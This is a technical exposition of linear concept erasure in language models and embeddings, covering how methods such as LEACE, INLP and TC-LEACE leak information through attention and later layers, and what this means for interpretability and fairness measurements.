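Language models such as BERT and Llama are transformers, stacks of blocks that keep one vector for each token. Each block has two parts. Attention gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector, a running sum called the residual stream.

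An eraser placed between two blocks edits the vectors passed between them and leaves the weights of all later blocks unchanged. After the edit, the vector $X_t$ at position $t$ has zero covariance with $Z_t$, a label of the word there, such as its part of speech. Later blocks may still be able to use $Z_t$, depending on what they compute from $X_t$ and what other information they receive.

### Routes past the eraser

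A block first multiplies each vector by three matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. These steps are affine, so the guarantee covers them, provided that no normalization comes between the eraser and the matrices. It does not cover the MLP's hidden units, which can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means. Nor does it cover the attention weights. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

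$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^{\top}k_s/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_u \exp(q_t^{\top}k_u/\sqrt{m})},$$

where $m$ is the length of a query. The exponent contains a product of two vectors, which is not an affine function of either position's input.

In the four-point dataset, neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone carries any information about $Z$. But if they are at different positions, and the query is $x_1$ and the key is $x_2$, their product reveals $Z$. With one other position whose score is zero, the attention weight on $x_2$ is 0.73 when $Z = 1$ and 0.27 when $Z = 0$. Even a nonlinear eraser that made each vector independent of $Z$ would not stop this leak, because the two vectors together still determine $Z$.

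Attention can also bring the concept back without any nonlinear step. In "the old boat", BERT's vectors for "the" and "old" may encode that a noun follows. A part-of-speech eraser removes the linear information that "old" is an adjective from that word's vector, but the vector can still covary with the label of "boat". Attention can copy this information to the position of "boat", where it is linearly available again one block after the erasure.

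Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, traced such a route in BERT. The model had to choose between verb forms such as "goes" and "go", which depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. They found that number information passes from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens in the sentence. An eraser applied at the noun's position after layer 8 would therefore be too late to stop that information from reaching the verb. BERT also encoded number in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, so an eraser fitted on one word class can miss the encoding in the other. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar expected circuit, in which number moves from a noun such as "man" to the last token before the verb.

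The remaining route depends on where exactly the eraser sits. Let $r$ be the eraser and $f$ the function that a block adds to the residual stream. If the eraser edits the stream itself, the next vector is $r(x) + f(r(x))$. The first part has no covariance with $Z$, so only the block's own contribution can restore any. If the eraser edits just the block's input, the next vector is $x + f(r(x))$, and its covariance with $Z$ is

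$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, Z) + \mathrm{Cov}(f(r(x)), Z).$$

The first term is the entire linear signal that the eraser was supposed to remove. It bypasses the block and reaches every later component without its own eraser. The guarantee for the block's input does not cover this term.

### Amnesic probing and its controls

Elazar and colleagues used two controls in their amnesic probing of BERT with INLP. The first removed the same number of directions as INLP did, but chose them at random, to measure the damage from losing dimensions alone. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after erasure from the final layer when the model can see the word it has to predict.

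| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency label | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity label | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The dependency result provides little evidence about dependency labels, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions ruins word prediction whichever directions are removed. The coarse part-of-speech result is much stronger evidence, since erasure lowered word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than random removal did.

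The second control gave the model the true label as an extra input and fine-tuned the word-prediction layer. After erasure of coarse part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, about what the same fine-tuning achieved without erasure. After erasure of dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, so erasing those labels must have removed other useful information too.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence than the overall drop in accuracy. When BERT predicted hidden words, erasing coarse part of speech reduced its accuracy on determiners from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, and random removal left accuracy on determiners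 at 84%.

### Recovery at later layers

Elazar and colleagues also erased each property at an earlier layer, let the remaining layers run, and trained new linear probes on the outputs of those layers. They edited whole layer outputs, so the residual stream did not bypass the eraser. They did not edit the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, so attention could still use those.

When the words were visible, later layers largely restored coarse part of speech after an early erasure. New probes scored only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy after an erasure in one of the first seven layers, compared with 17 to 46 points below after an erasure in the second half of the network. For hidden words, earlier erasures caused larger losses. After an erasure at layer 2, later probes never scored above 42.1%, while always guessing the most common tag scores 31.8%.

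These results show that linear guardedness at one layer of a trained language model often does not last, but they don't show how it is lost. Hidden units could have decoded a nonlinear remainder at the same position, or attention could have brought in the information from neighbouring words. The difference between visible and hidden words suggests that the word's own identity matters. A visible word's vector contains much more than its tag, and a later layer can use the word's identity to compute the tag again.

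*LEACE* repeated the behavioural part of this experiment on BERT, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time with the words visible. The LEACE method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. Erasure with LEACE changed word prediction only mildly up to layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11, and that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech.

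Elazar and colleagues' data support the second conclusion. After they subtracted the effect of random removal, INLP's largest effect on visible words was also at layer 11, at 41 points. The recovery results make the first conclusion less secure. Erasing part of speech at layer 3 may do little harm because BERT doesn't need it there, or because the next nine layers rebuild it. After layer 11, only one layer is left to rebuild it.

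### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore a concept, one response is to erase it again at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. INLP is unsuitable for it, because removing dozens of dimensions at each layer makes the model's output collapse into gibberish. Their procedure uses LEACE instead:

1. Run a labelled sample of text through the embedding layer, which produces the vectors for the first block.
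2. Fit a LEACE eraser on these vectors and their labels.
3. Apply the eraser to the vectors.
4. Run the block on the erased vectors to obtain the input to the next block.
5. Repeat the last three steps for each remaining block.

The fitting order matters because an edit at one layer changes the data at all later layers. An eraser with matrix $M$ works only if $M\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$ for the vectors it receives. If someone fitted all the erasers on the unedited model and then switched them on together, the second eraser would remove the directions that covary with $Z$ in the unedited model, but after the first erasure the block may encode what remains of $Z$ in other directions. Fitting the erasers in sequence makes each one exact for the vectors it receives, at least on the fitting sample.

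In their experiments, Belrose and colleagues placed each eraser immediately after the normalization at a block's input, so the block's first matrices receive guarded vectors. If the eraser came before the normalization, the guarded vectors would be rescaled before they reached those matrices, which could make the class means unequal again.

This placement leaves the residual stream itself unedited, because in Llama and Pythia, the two model families tested, normalization applies to a copy of the stream that goes into the block. Whatever the embedding layer or a block writes to the stream can therefore reach the output layer. Scrubbing guards the input of every block but not the final vector from which the model predicts the next token.

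Scrubbing limits how the blocks can use a concept. If a block decodes part of speech from nonlinear information left after erasure, or attention copies it from a neighbouring position, the next eraser removes the result if it covaries with the label at the current position. Nonlinear information can still pass through every eraser, and each block can decode it internally.

### Part-of-speech results

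Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens and evaluated them on about as many new ones, using part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same rank at every layer. They also tried Spectral Attribute Removal (SAL), an earlier method that achieves linear guardedness but makes larger changes. The table gives the models' loss in bits per byte. The last column is the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies.

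| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
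| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues read this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute the larger losses under SAL to damage to other information, and note that SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the concept's effect.

The same caution applies to LEACE. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses token frequencies alone. Losing part-of-speech information should make a model less certain, but it doesn't explain why the model would do worse than that baseline. The frozen layers were evidently making confident wrong predictions from inputs unlike any in their training.

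The random control is also weak because it matches the rank of the erasure but not the amount of variance removed. A random 17-dimensional subspace contains on average 0.4% of the variance of LLaMA 7B's 4,096-dimensional vectors, while directions that separate parts of speech probably contain far more. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), which applies LEACE to each layer of BERT, uses a random control matched in energy instead. A similar control here would make it clearer how much of the increase under scrubbing comes from the concept.

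### Inferring removal or use from behaviour

A frozen head can lose accuracy after erasure even when the representation still determines $Z$. Suppose each of the four points has a third coordinate equal to $x_1x_2$, so that the representation contains $Z$ twice, once linearly and once as a product of the first two coordinates. LEACE sets the third coordinate to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. A frozen head that uses only the third coordinate falls from 100% accuracy to 50%, while one that multiplies the first two coordinates still predicts $Z$ perfectly.

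A rise in loss shows that the frozen layers relied on something the edit removed, or that the edit disrupted them in another way. It does not show that the concept is gone. Using nonlinear probes, Avitan and colleagues found plenty of information about gender, safety and sycophancy in activations after LEACE, whether or not the later layers used it.

An edit can change behaviour without removing any linear information. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a soft filter that shrinks some directions of an activation but deletes none. The filter's matrix $A$ has an inverse, so a linear probe with weights $A^{-\top}w$ and an adjusted intercept gives the same scores after the filter as a probe with weights $w$ gave before it. Averaged over three language models and seven target concepts, newly fitted probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after the filter.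 Frozen layers can't adjust their weights in this way, so they receive a weaker signal. LEACE and INLP did reduce the accuracy of new linear probes, but the study generated no responses after erasure, so it doesn't show how erasure affects behaviour.

An unchanged output after an erasure does not show that the model didn't use the concept. Lasri and colleagues chose subject-verb agreement because no model can solve it without grammatical number. If a model still chose the right verb after an erasure, it must have obtained number from another encoding or another position. With most tasks, nobody knows in advance whether the concept is necessary, so researchers could easily mistake the same result for evidence that the model ignores it.

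They also argue, citing the data-processing inequality, that a model can use a property only if a probe can extract it. This does not follow for a linear probe like theirs, but their positive finding doesn't depend on that argument, because erasing the linear encoding impaired agreement in BERT.

The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT lowered accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%. At some other layers, the same kind of erasure improved accuracy, which the paper attributes to the removal of misleading similarities between sentences. In Elazar and colleagues' tests with masked words, erasing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers.

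### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to check an edit before interpreting its effect on behaviour. They train validation probes on unedited vectors and apply them to edited ones. Completeness measures whether the edit has done what it should to the target concept. If the edit is meant to remove a concept with $k$ values, the ideal probe output is the uniform distribution $U$, and completeness is

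$$1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, U),$$

where $\hat{P}$ is the probe's actual output and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Selectivity measures how little the probe outputs for other concepts change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit must do well on both.

They tested subject-verb agreement in BERT, with the subject's number as the target and the number of a distracting noun as the other concept. In "the boy with the keys", for example, an edit should affect the number of "boy" but not of "keys". Besides INLP and RLACE, they tested counterfactual edits, which change singular to plural or the reverse. AlterRep does this linearly with the same classifiers as INLP. FGSM, a gradient-based method, changes the vector until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite value. These are the scores at the final layer,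 with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The removal methods had the lowest reliability at nearly every layer. Nonlinear counterfactual edits were best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues take this as a hint that BERT encodes number more linearly in its later layers, and warn that evidence for linear encoding at the final layer may not generalize to earlier ones.

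Linear guardedness can hold even when completeness is low. Guardedness rules out a useful linear probe trained on the erased vectors, while high completeness means that a probe trained before erasure has become uncertain. For a two-valued concept, a completeness of 0.33 means that the old probe gives on average about 83% probability to one of the values, whether or not that value is correct. Suppose that after erasure the probe's score is +5 for half of each concept group and −5 for the other half. Completeness is close to zero because the probe is always confident, but its predictions are independent of the concept.

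The behaviour of a probe trained before erasure is still relevant to a frozen model, because the model's later layers were also trained on unedited vectors. Canby and colleagues note that earlier critics of erasure mostly asked whether a model could learn to use the information that remained, while interpretability researchers ask whether the existing model already uses it. Canby and colleagues suspect that the low scores come from the idea of removal itself. Every subject in an English sentence has grammatical number, so no real input corresponds to the erased vector, and neither probes nor later layers were trained on vectors like it.

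AlterRep gives the clearest behavioural result. BERT normally chose the right verb form in 98.6% of the sentences, but after most AlterRep edits it almost always chose the wrong one. If the edits had only damaged the model, it would have been right about half of the time. The reversal therefore shows that the output layer uses the linear encoding of number that INLP's classifiers found. A drop in accuracy after removing that encoding would be weaker evidence.

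According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), stronger edits may transform the concept more completely, but they can also cause more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a new counterfactual method on Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. Its comparison includes AlterRep and two gradient-based methods but no method that removes a concept.

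### Erasure and steering in newer models

Developers often control language models by steering, which means editing activations along a concept direction while the model generates text. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that one form of steering is a special case of LEACE. Let $s$ be the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. Steering in erasure mode replaces an activation $h$ with

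$$h - (s^{\top}h)\,s.$$

To compare this with LEACE, assume that the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. The whitening matrix $W$ is then also the identity, and for a concept with frequency $p$, the covariance between the activations and the label is $p(1-p)s$. LEACE projects out this direction, which gives $h - (s^{\top}h)s/\lVert s\rVert^2$. The two formulas agree if $s$ has length 1.

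Real activations are not standardized like this, but the assumptions about mean and covariance are needed only to make the change as small as possible. Removing the direction $s$ makes the class means equal whatever the covariance, as long as $s$ has length 1. Erasure by steering therefore provides the same linear guarantee as LEACE, and information about the class can still reach later layers in the same ways.

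Gaintseva and colleagues mainly tested switching, in which a stronger edit reverses the concept's direction. They tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness in Llama 2 7B by editing the self-attention activations at every layer. At the highest strength in their main results, ordinary steering did not reduce the toxicity score, which was 0.380 compared with 0.371 without an edit, but it lowered a rating of how well the model handled unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. A version based on LEACE preserved the unrelated concepts and lowered toxicity to 0.346. MidSteer, which gives toxicity the linear relationship to the activations that helpfulness had, lowered it to 0.281. So even a large change to the linear encoding of toxicity changed the model's toxicity only moderately.

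Other recent studies that apply erasure to language models are less careful about what it guarantees. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase a concept of political inclination and describes it as reducing prediction of the concept to random chance. This guarantee applies to linear probes fitted with a convex loss and does not extend to a model's nonlinear layers.

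*LIBERTy* (2026) measures a concept's effect as the difference between a model's predictions before and after LEACE. It does this only on a disease-detection dataset, arguing that LEACE assumes one value of the concept means absence, as with a missing symptom. But LEACE's formula treats both values alike. If 30% of patients have a symptom, LEACE moves every patient's representation to the overall average along the removed direction, which is 30% of the way from the average for patients without the symptom to the average for patients with it. The model's prediction after LEACE is therefore not its prediction for a patient without the symptom.

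*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) studies hiring decisions and uses edits closely related to concept erasure. It reports that models that appear fair in simple tests can show race and gender bias of up to 12% when the prompt includes realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. An edited model that treats groups equally on one set of prompts may therefore treat them unequally on another, where different context reaches the later layers through attention.

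## Linear heads refitted on erased representations

People who erase a concept for fairness usually train a new head on the erased vectors rather than keep the old one. The new head can adapt to the edit, unlike the frozen layers of a language model. If the new head is linear, guardedness ensures that each of its scores has the same average for women as for men. But the usual measure of bias does not compare average scores, and in the best-known experiment, refitting the head undid most of the improvement in that measure.

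### The refit on biographies

*LEACE* measures the bias of profession classifiers as the INLP paper did, by the TPR gap between women and men in each profession $y$. The root mean square over the set $C$ of professions summarizes the gaps:

$$\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\big(\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},\,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},\,y}\big)^2}.$$

Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, but it also hides which gender a classifier favours. Every profession has equal weight, however few people it contains. These are the results for BERT's vectors of the biographies:

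| Vectors and head | Accuracy on professions | RMS gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, head refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not given |

Erasure lowered accuracy by 2 points. Refitting recovered 0.8 points but reversed about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The paper is somewhat unclear about the middle row, because it describes that classifier too as fitted on the erased vectors. The later mention of "re-fitting" makes most sense if the middle row comes from a head trained on the original vectors and then applied to the erased ones.

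On that reading, the last two rows use the same erased vectors, so both heads have the same linear guarantee, yet one gap is nearly twice the other. Guardedness alone therefore cannot explain the low gap in the middle row, which depended on the old head's weights. This is a single experiment on one dataset, with no reported margin of error, but the theory explains why guardedness does not limit the gap.

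### Averages over everyone and averages within a profession

Guardedness makes the average score equal for women and men overall, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. Equality overall conflicts with equality within a profession if the profession is more common among women than among men and the score is informative about it, as in the first section's example of nurses and surgeons.

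He and colleagues prove this for a two-valued task label $Y$, such as nurse or surgeon. Let $\pi_z$ be the share of people with $Y = 1$ in concept group $z$, and let $\beta = \pi_1 - \pi_0$ measure the association between task and concept. Suppose that an affine score reveals nothing about $Z$ on average once $Y$ is known, so that it averages $g_1$ for everyone with $Y = 1$ and $g_0$ for everyone with $Y = 0$. The proof takes three steps:

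1. The average score in group $z$ is $g_0 + \pi_z(g_1 - g_0)$.
2. The averages of the two groups therefore differ by $\beta(g_1 - g_0)$.
3. Guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If $\beta \neq 0$, then $g_1 = g_0$, and the score does not separate the task labels on average.

A useful score on guarded vectors must therefore differ between the two groups within at least one task label (here, a profession). If the score separates the labels by the same distance $d$ in both groups, the group $Z = 1$ must score lower by $\beta d$ within each label. This offset grows as the head separates the labels better.

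The conflict remains even if $X$ is fully independent of $Z$, because the same three steps then apply to every bounded function of a score. So no score, linear or not, can be both informative about the task and independent of the concept within each task label. Fairness researchers call this the incompatibility of independence and separation.

A small example shows what happens to the labels. As before, there are as many women as men, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons, so $\beta = 0.6$. The representation has two coordinates. The first is $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for surgeons, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. The second is $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men.

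A logistic regression on these vectors learns the log-odds $2x_1 + 1.39x_2$, so being a woman raises its predicted probability that someone is a nurse. The covariance of the vector with gender points along $(0.6, 1)$, and LEACE maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(s, 0)$, where $s = x_1 - 0.6x_2$. A head refitted on the erased vectors can therefore use only $s$, and by symmetry its cut-off is zero.

| Group | Share of people | Average of $s$ | Labelled correctly before erasure | Labelled correctly after LEACE and refit |
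|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40% | 0.4 | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| Male nurses | 10% | 1.6 | 62.1% | 94.5% |
| Female surgeons | 10% | −1.6 | 62.1% | 94.5% |
| Male surgeons | 40% | −0.4 | 95.5% | 65.5% |

The score averages zero for both women and men, as guardedness requires. Before erasure, the head recognized female nurses 33 points more often than male nurses. After erasure, it recognizes them 29 points less often. The RMS gap falls only from 0.334 to 0.290, and it does not show that the bias has changed direction. Accuracy falls from 89% to 71% because the new offset harms the majority group in each profession.

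This forced offset is probably not the main reason for the 0.158 on the biographies. With 28 professions, the average profession contains under 4% of the people. For most professions, the percentage of women who work in it and the percentage of men who do can therefore differ by only a few points, which makes the offset $\beta d$ small.

A more likely reason is that LEACE removes too little. For a two-valued concept, it deletes only the direction along which $X$ covaries with $Z$ overall. Let $c_y$ be the covariance between $X$ and $Z$ among people with task label $y$. He et al. show that LEACE eliminates the linear signal within label $y$ only if $c_y$ is zero or parallel to the deleted direction. If biographies of nurses reveal gender through different features than biographies of surgeons do, a single deletion cannot remove both signals, even if gender and profession are independent. A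 refitted head can then use any remaining gender signal that helps predict profession. The published figures do not establish that this happened, and a correlation for the refitted head would have helped distinguish leftover stereotyping from overcorrection.

### Leakage within task labels

The size of the conflict in the covariances follows from one identity. Let $q$ be the share of people with $Y = 1$, $\rho_y$ the share with $Z = 1$ among those with label $y$, and $\mu_y$ the average vector for that label. If the representation is linearly guarded overall, then

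$$(1 - q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1 - q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where every quantity refers to the erased vectors. The left-hand side is the average linear leakage within task labels. The right-hand side is the association between task and concept multiplied by the linear task signal that survives. It is zero only if one of those two is zero.

To measure the leakage, He and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the concept from the erased vector and the true task label. They computed the AUROC within each label and averaged the two values. A classifier that uses only the task label scores 0.5.

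On the 85 CelebA pairs, this average was between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, depending on the encoder. That is 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance that the same kind of attack had on the unedited vectors. Most of the remaining advantage comes from nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove. A logistic regression given the task label reached 0.579 on CLIP embeddings, and 0.619 on the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Sampling error in the eraser accounts for some of that figure, but the increase with stronger association is consistent with the identity.

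The chest radiographs are a harder test because $\beta$ is about 0.77 there. These results are for RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest radiographs, with the eraser fitted and tested on different patients. The last column is for a modified eraser, described below.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, refitted linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
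| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, stronger attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

After LEACE, the refitted linear head lost 0.176 on its own task. The small neural network lost only 0.021, so most of the diagnostic information remained in the vectors in a form that a linear head could not use. A linear eraser hides the erased concept and lowers task performance mainly for linear heads.

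As the nurse example predicts, the loss was largest for images showing a pneumothorax with a tube. On the original vectors, the linear head ranked these above images with neither 95% of the time, and ranked untreated pneumothoraces above images with neither 89% of the time. The head was evidently using the tube as a shortcut. After LEACE, the figures fell to about 61% and 81%, so a tube now counted almost as evidence against pneumothorax.

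He and colleagues also derive a formula for this loss. Suppose that the scores are normal with the same variance in every group, and that the task labels lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart within each concept group. Without an offset, a random positive example outranks a random negative one with probability $\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$. Guardedness changes this for pairs from different concept groups. For a positive $\beta$, the probability becomes

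$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1 - \beta)\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

when the positive example has $Z = 1$ and the negative one $Z = 0$, and the same expression with $1 + \beta$ in the reverse case. In the nurse example, $\Delta$ is 2. A female nurse outranks a female surgeon 92% of the time but outranks a male surgeon only 71% of the time, whereas a male nurse outranks a female surgeon 99% of the time. The pairs that suffer make up 64% of all pairs of a nurse and a surgeon, and the pairs that gain make up 4%.

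On CelebA, the formula explained 92% to 96% of the variation between attribute pairs in this part of the linear head's loss, using only measurements made before erasure. On the radiographs, it overestimated the loss (0.146 instead of 0.128) because the group means were only approximately equal on new patients. A practitioner can therefore estimate a linear head's loss from overall guardedness fairly well before erasure.

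Common audits can miss leakage among examples with the same label. One audit checks whether an attacker does better with the erased vectors than with the task label alone. The erased radiograph vectors pass this audit, because the attack on them reached 0.804, below the 0.886 reached with the diagnosis alone. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still use the vectors to tell who had a tube, with an AUROC of 0.771.

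### Erasing within each task label

If the aim is equal treatment of people who share a task label, the eraser can target that directly. He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which removes the covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of the overall one:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi_C\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection. $W$ is again the whitening matrix, and $\Pi_C$ projects onto the span of $Wc_0$ and $Wc_1$, which has at most two dimensions. After erasure, women and men with the same task label have the same average vector on the fitting data. Fitting requires gender and task labels for every example, but the resulting eraser is a single affine map that can be applied to new vectors without labels.

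In the nurse example, gender appears within each profession only in the second coordinate. TC-LEACE leaves $x_1$ as the only linear information, and a refitted head labels 84.1% of every group correctly, so the gap is zero. But in general, equal average scores for women and men within a profession do not guarantee equal true positive rates, because their scores can still differ in spread or shape.

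TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. On the fitting data, the covariance that remains is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y),$$

which is what one would expect if the vectors revealed the concept only through the task label. In the example, $x_1$ averages $0.6$ for women and $-0.6$ for men, and a linear classifier can guess gender from it with about 70% accuracy. Someone who wants women and men to receive the same average score regardless of profession should not use TC-LEACE. For someone who wants equal treatment within a profession, ordinary LEACE pays for the wrong kind of equality.

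On the radiographs, TC-LEACE reduced the linear head's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. The head also became better at telling untreated pneumothoraces from images with neither condition (0.854, compared with 0.808 after LEACE), so the gain didn't come only from restoring the shortcut. Leakage within a diagnosis was about the same as after LEACE, but an audit that ignored the diagnosis would have shown more leakage after TC-LEACE (0.857, compared with 0.804).

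Logistic regression found slightly more tube information within a diagnosis after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, despite TC-LEACE's guarantee. The increase came from the patients without pneumothorax. Only about 100 of them in each fitting sample had a tube, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. When He and colleagues fitted the eraser on the vectors it had to protect, the logistic regression's score fell to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups.

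The advantage is smaller on CelebA. Among the third of the pairs with the strongest associations, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss on pairs from different concept groups. Among the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the researchers' pre-specified significance test after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from pairs with strong associations, and the only evidence from a realistic application is one pair of labels at one hospital.

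A different method for medical embeddings made the concept easier to recover within a diagnosis. It regresses the vectors on the concept and subtracts the fitted part from each one, which requires every vector's concept label. The subtraction moves the two concept groups by different amounts along the task direction, which makes them easier to tell apart within each diagnosis. A neural-network attacker's AUROC within a diagnosis was 0.066 to 0.142 higher than on the unedited vectors.

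### Erasers with the same null space

LEACE's advantage of changing the vectors least can make no difference to a refitted linear head. After an eraser $x \mapsto Px + b$, a head with weights $\theta$ gives the original vector $x$ a score of $(P^{\top}\theta)^{\top}x$ plus a constant. As $\theta$ ranges over all possible weights, $P^{\top}\theta$ ranges over all vectors orthogonal to the null space of $P$ (the directions that $P$ maps to zero). The head can therefore compute exactly the same functions of $x$ after any two erasers with the same null space.

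Training a linear head to its optimum without regularization gives the best function that a linear head can compute from the erased representation. If two erasers leave the same set of functions available, the refitted heads make the same predictions, though their weights differ. The same argument applies to a softmax head with many classes.

For a two-valued concept, many erasers share a null space. Guardedness requires only that the null space contain the columns of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which for two values span a single direction. LEACE and orthogonal projection along the difference in class means both delete only that direction. They differ only in where they put the rest of each vector. If the biography heads had no regularization, the refitted gap of 0.158 would have been the same for either method. The old head's gap of 0.084 depended on where LEACE puts the rest of each vector.

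Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters rely on the freedom to choose that placement. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, note that erasers often damage useful information along with the concept. Their method, SPLINCE, is a projection that removes all covariance with the concept and keeps the covariance with a task label exactly as it was:

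$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}.$$

Both conditions can hold only if $\Sigma_{XY}$ does not lie in the direction being deleted. The second condition preserves both the length and the direction of $\Sigma_{XY}$. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving only the length would be a weaker requirement. The difference matters for a frozen head because its weights were fitted to a task signal in a particular direction.

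In the nurse example, the covariance with profession points along $(1, 0.6)$. LEACE changes it to $(0.64, 0)$, while SPLINCE preserves it by mapping each vector to $(1, 0.6)\,s/0.64$. Both outputs depend on $x$ only through $s$. The head trained on the original vectors responds to them differently:

| Eraser | Log-odds from the old head | Log-odds from an unregularized refit |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | $0.86s$ | about $s$ |
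| LEACE | $2s$ | about $s$ |
| SPLINCE | $4.42s$ | about $s$ |

All the heads assign the same labels here because every cut-off is at zero, but with more dimensions the old head's labels can differ too. SPLINCE makes the old head overconfident in this example because it restores the task signal to full strength and amplifies the noise in $s$ by the same factor.

If a refitted head is regularized, where the eraser places the points matters too. A penalty on squared weights favours functions that need only small weights, and the farther apart the eraser leaves the points, the smaller the weights can be. In the example, SPLINCE spreads the points 1.82 times as widely as LEACE, so the same log-odds incur a penalty 3.3 times smaller. A penalized head will therefore use more of the surviving task signal after SPLINCE than after LEACE.

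With light regularization, the difference is tiny in practice. He and colleagues compared linear classifiers retrained on the radiographs after SPLINCE and after LEACE, with a mild penalty on squared weights. Their AUROC differed by at most 0.003 when the eraser was fitted on other patients and by at most 0.009 when it was fitted on the vectors it had to protect.

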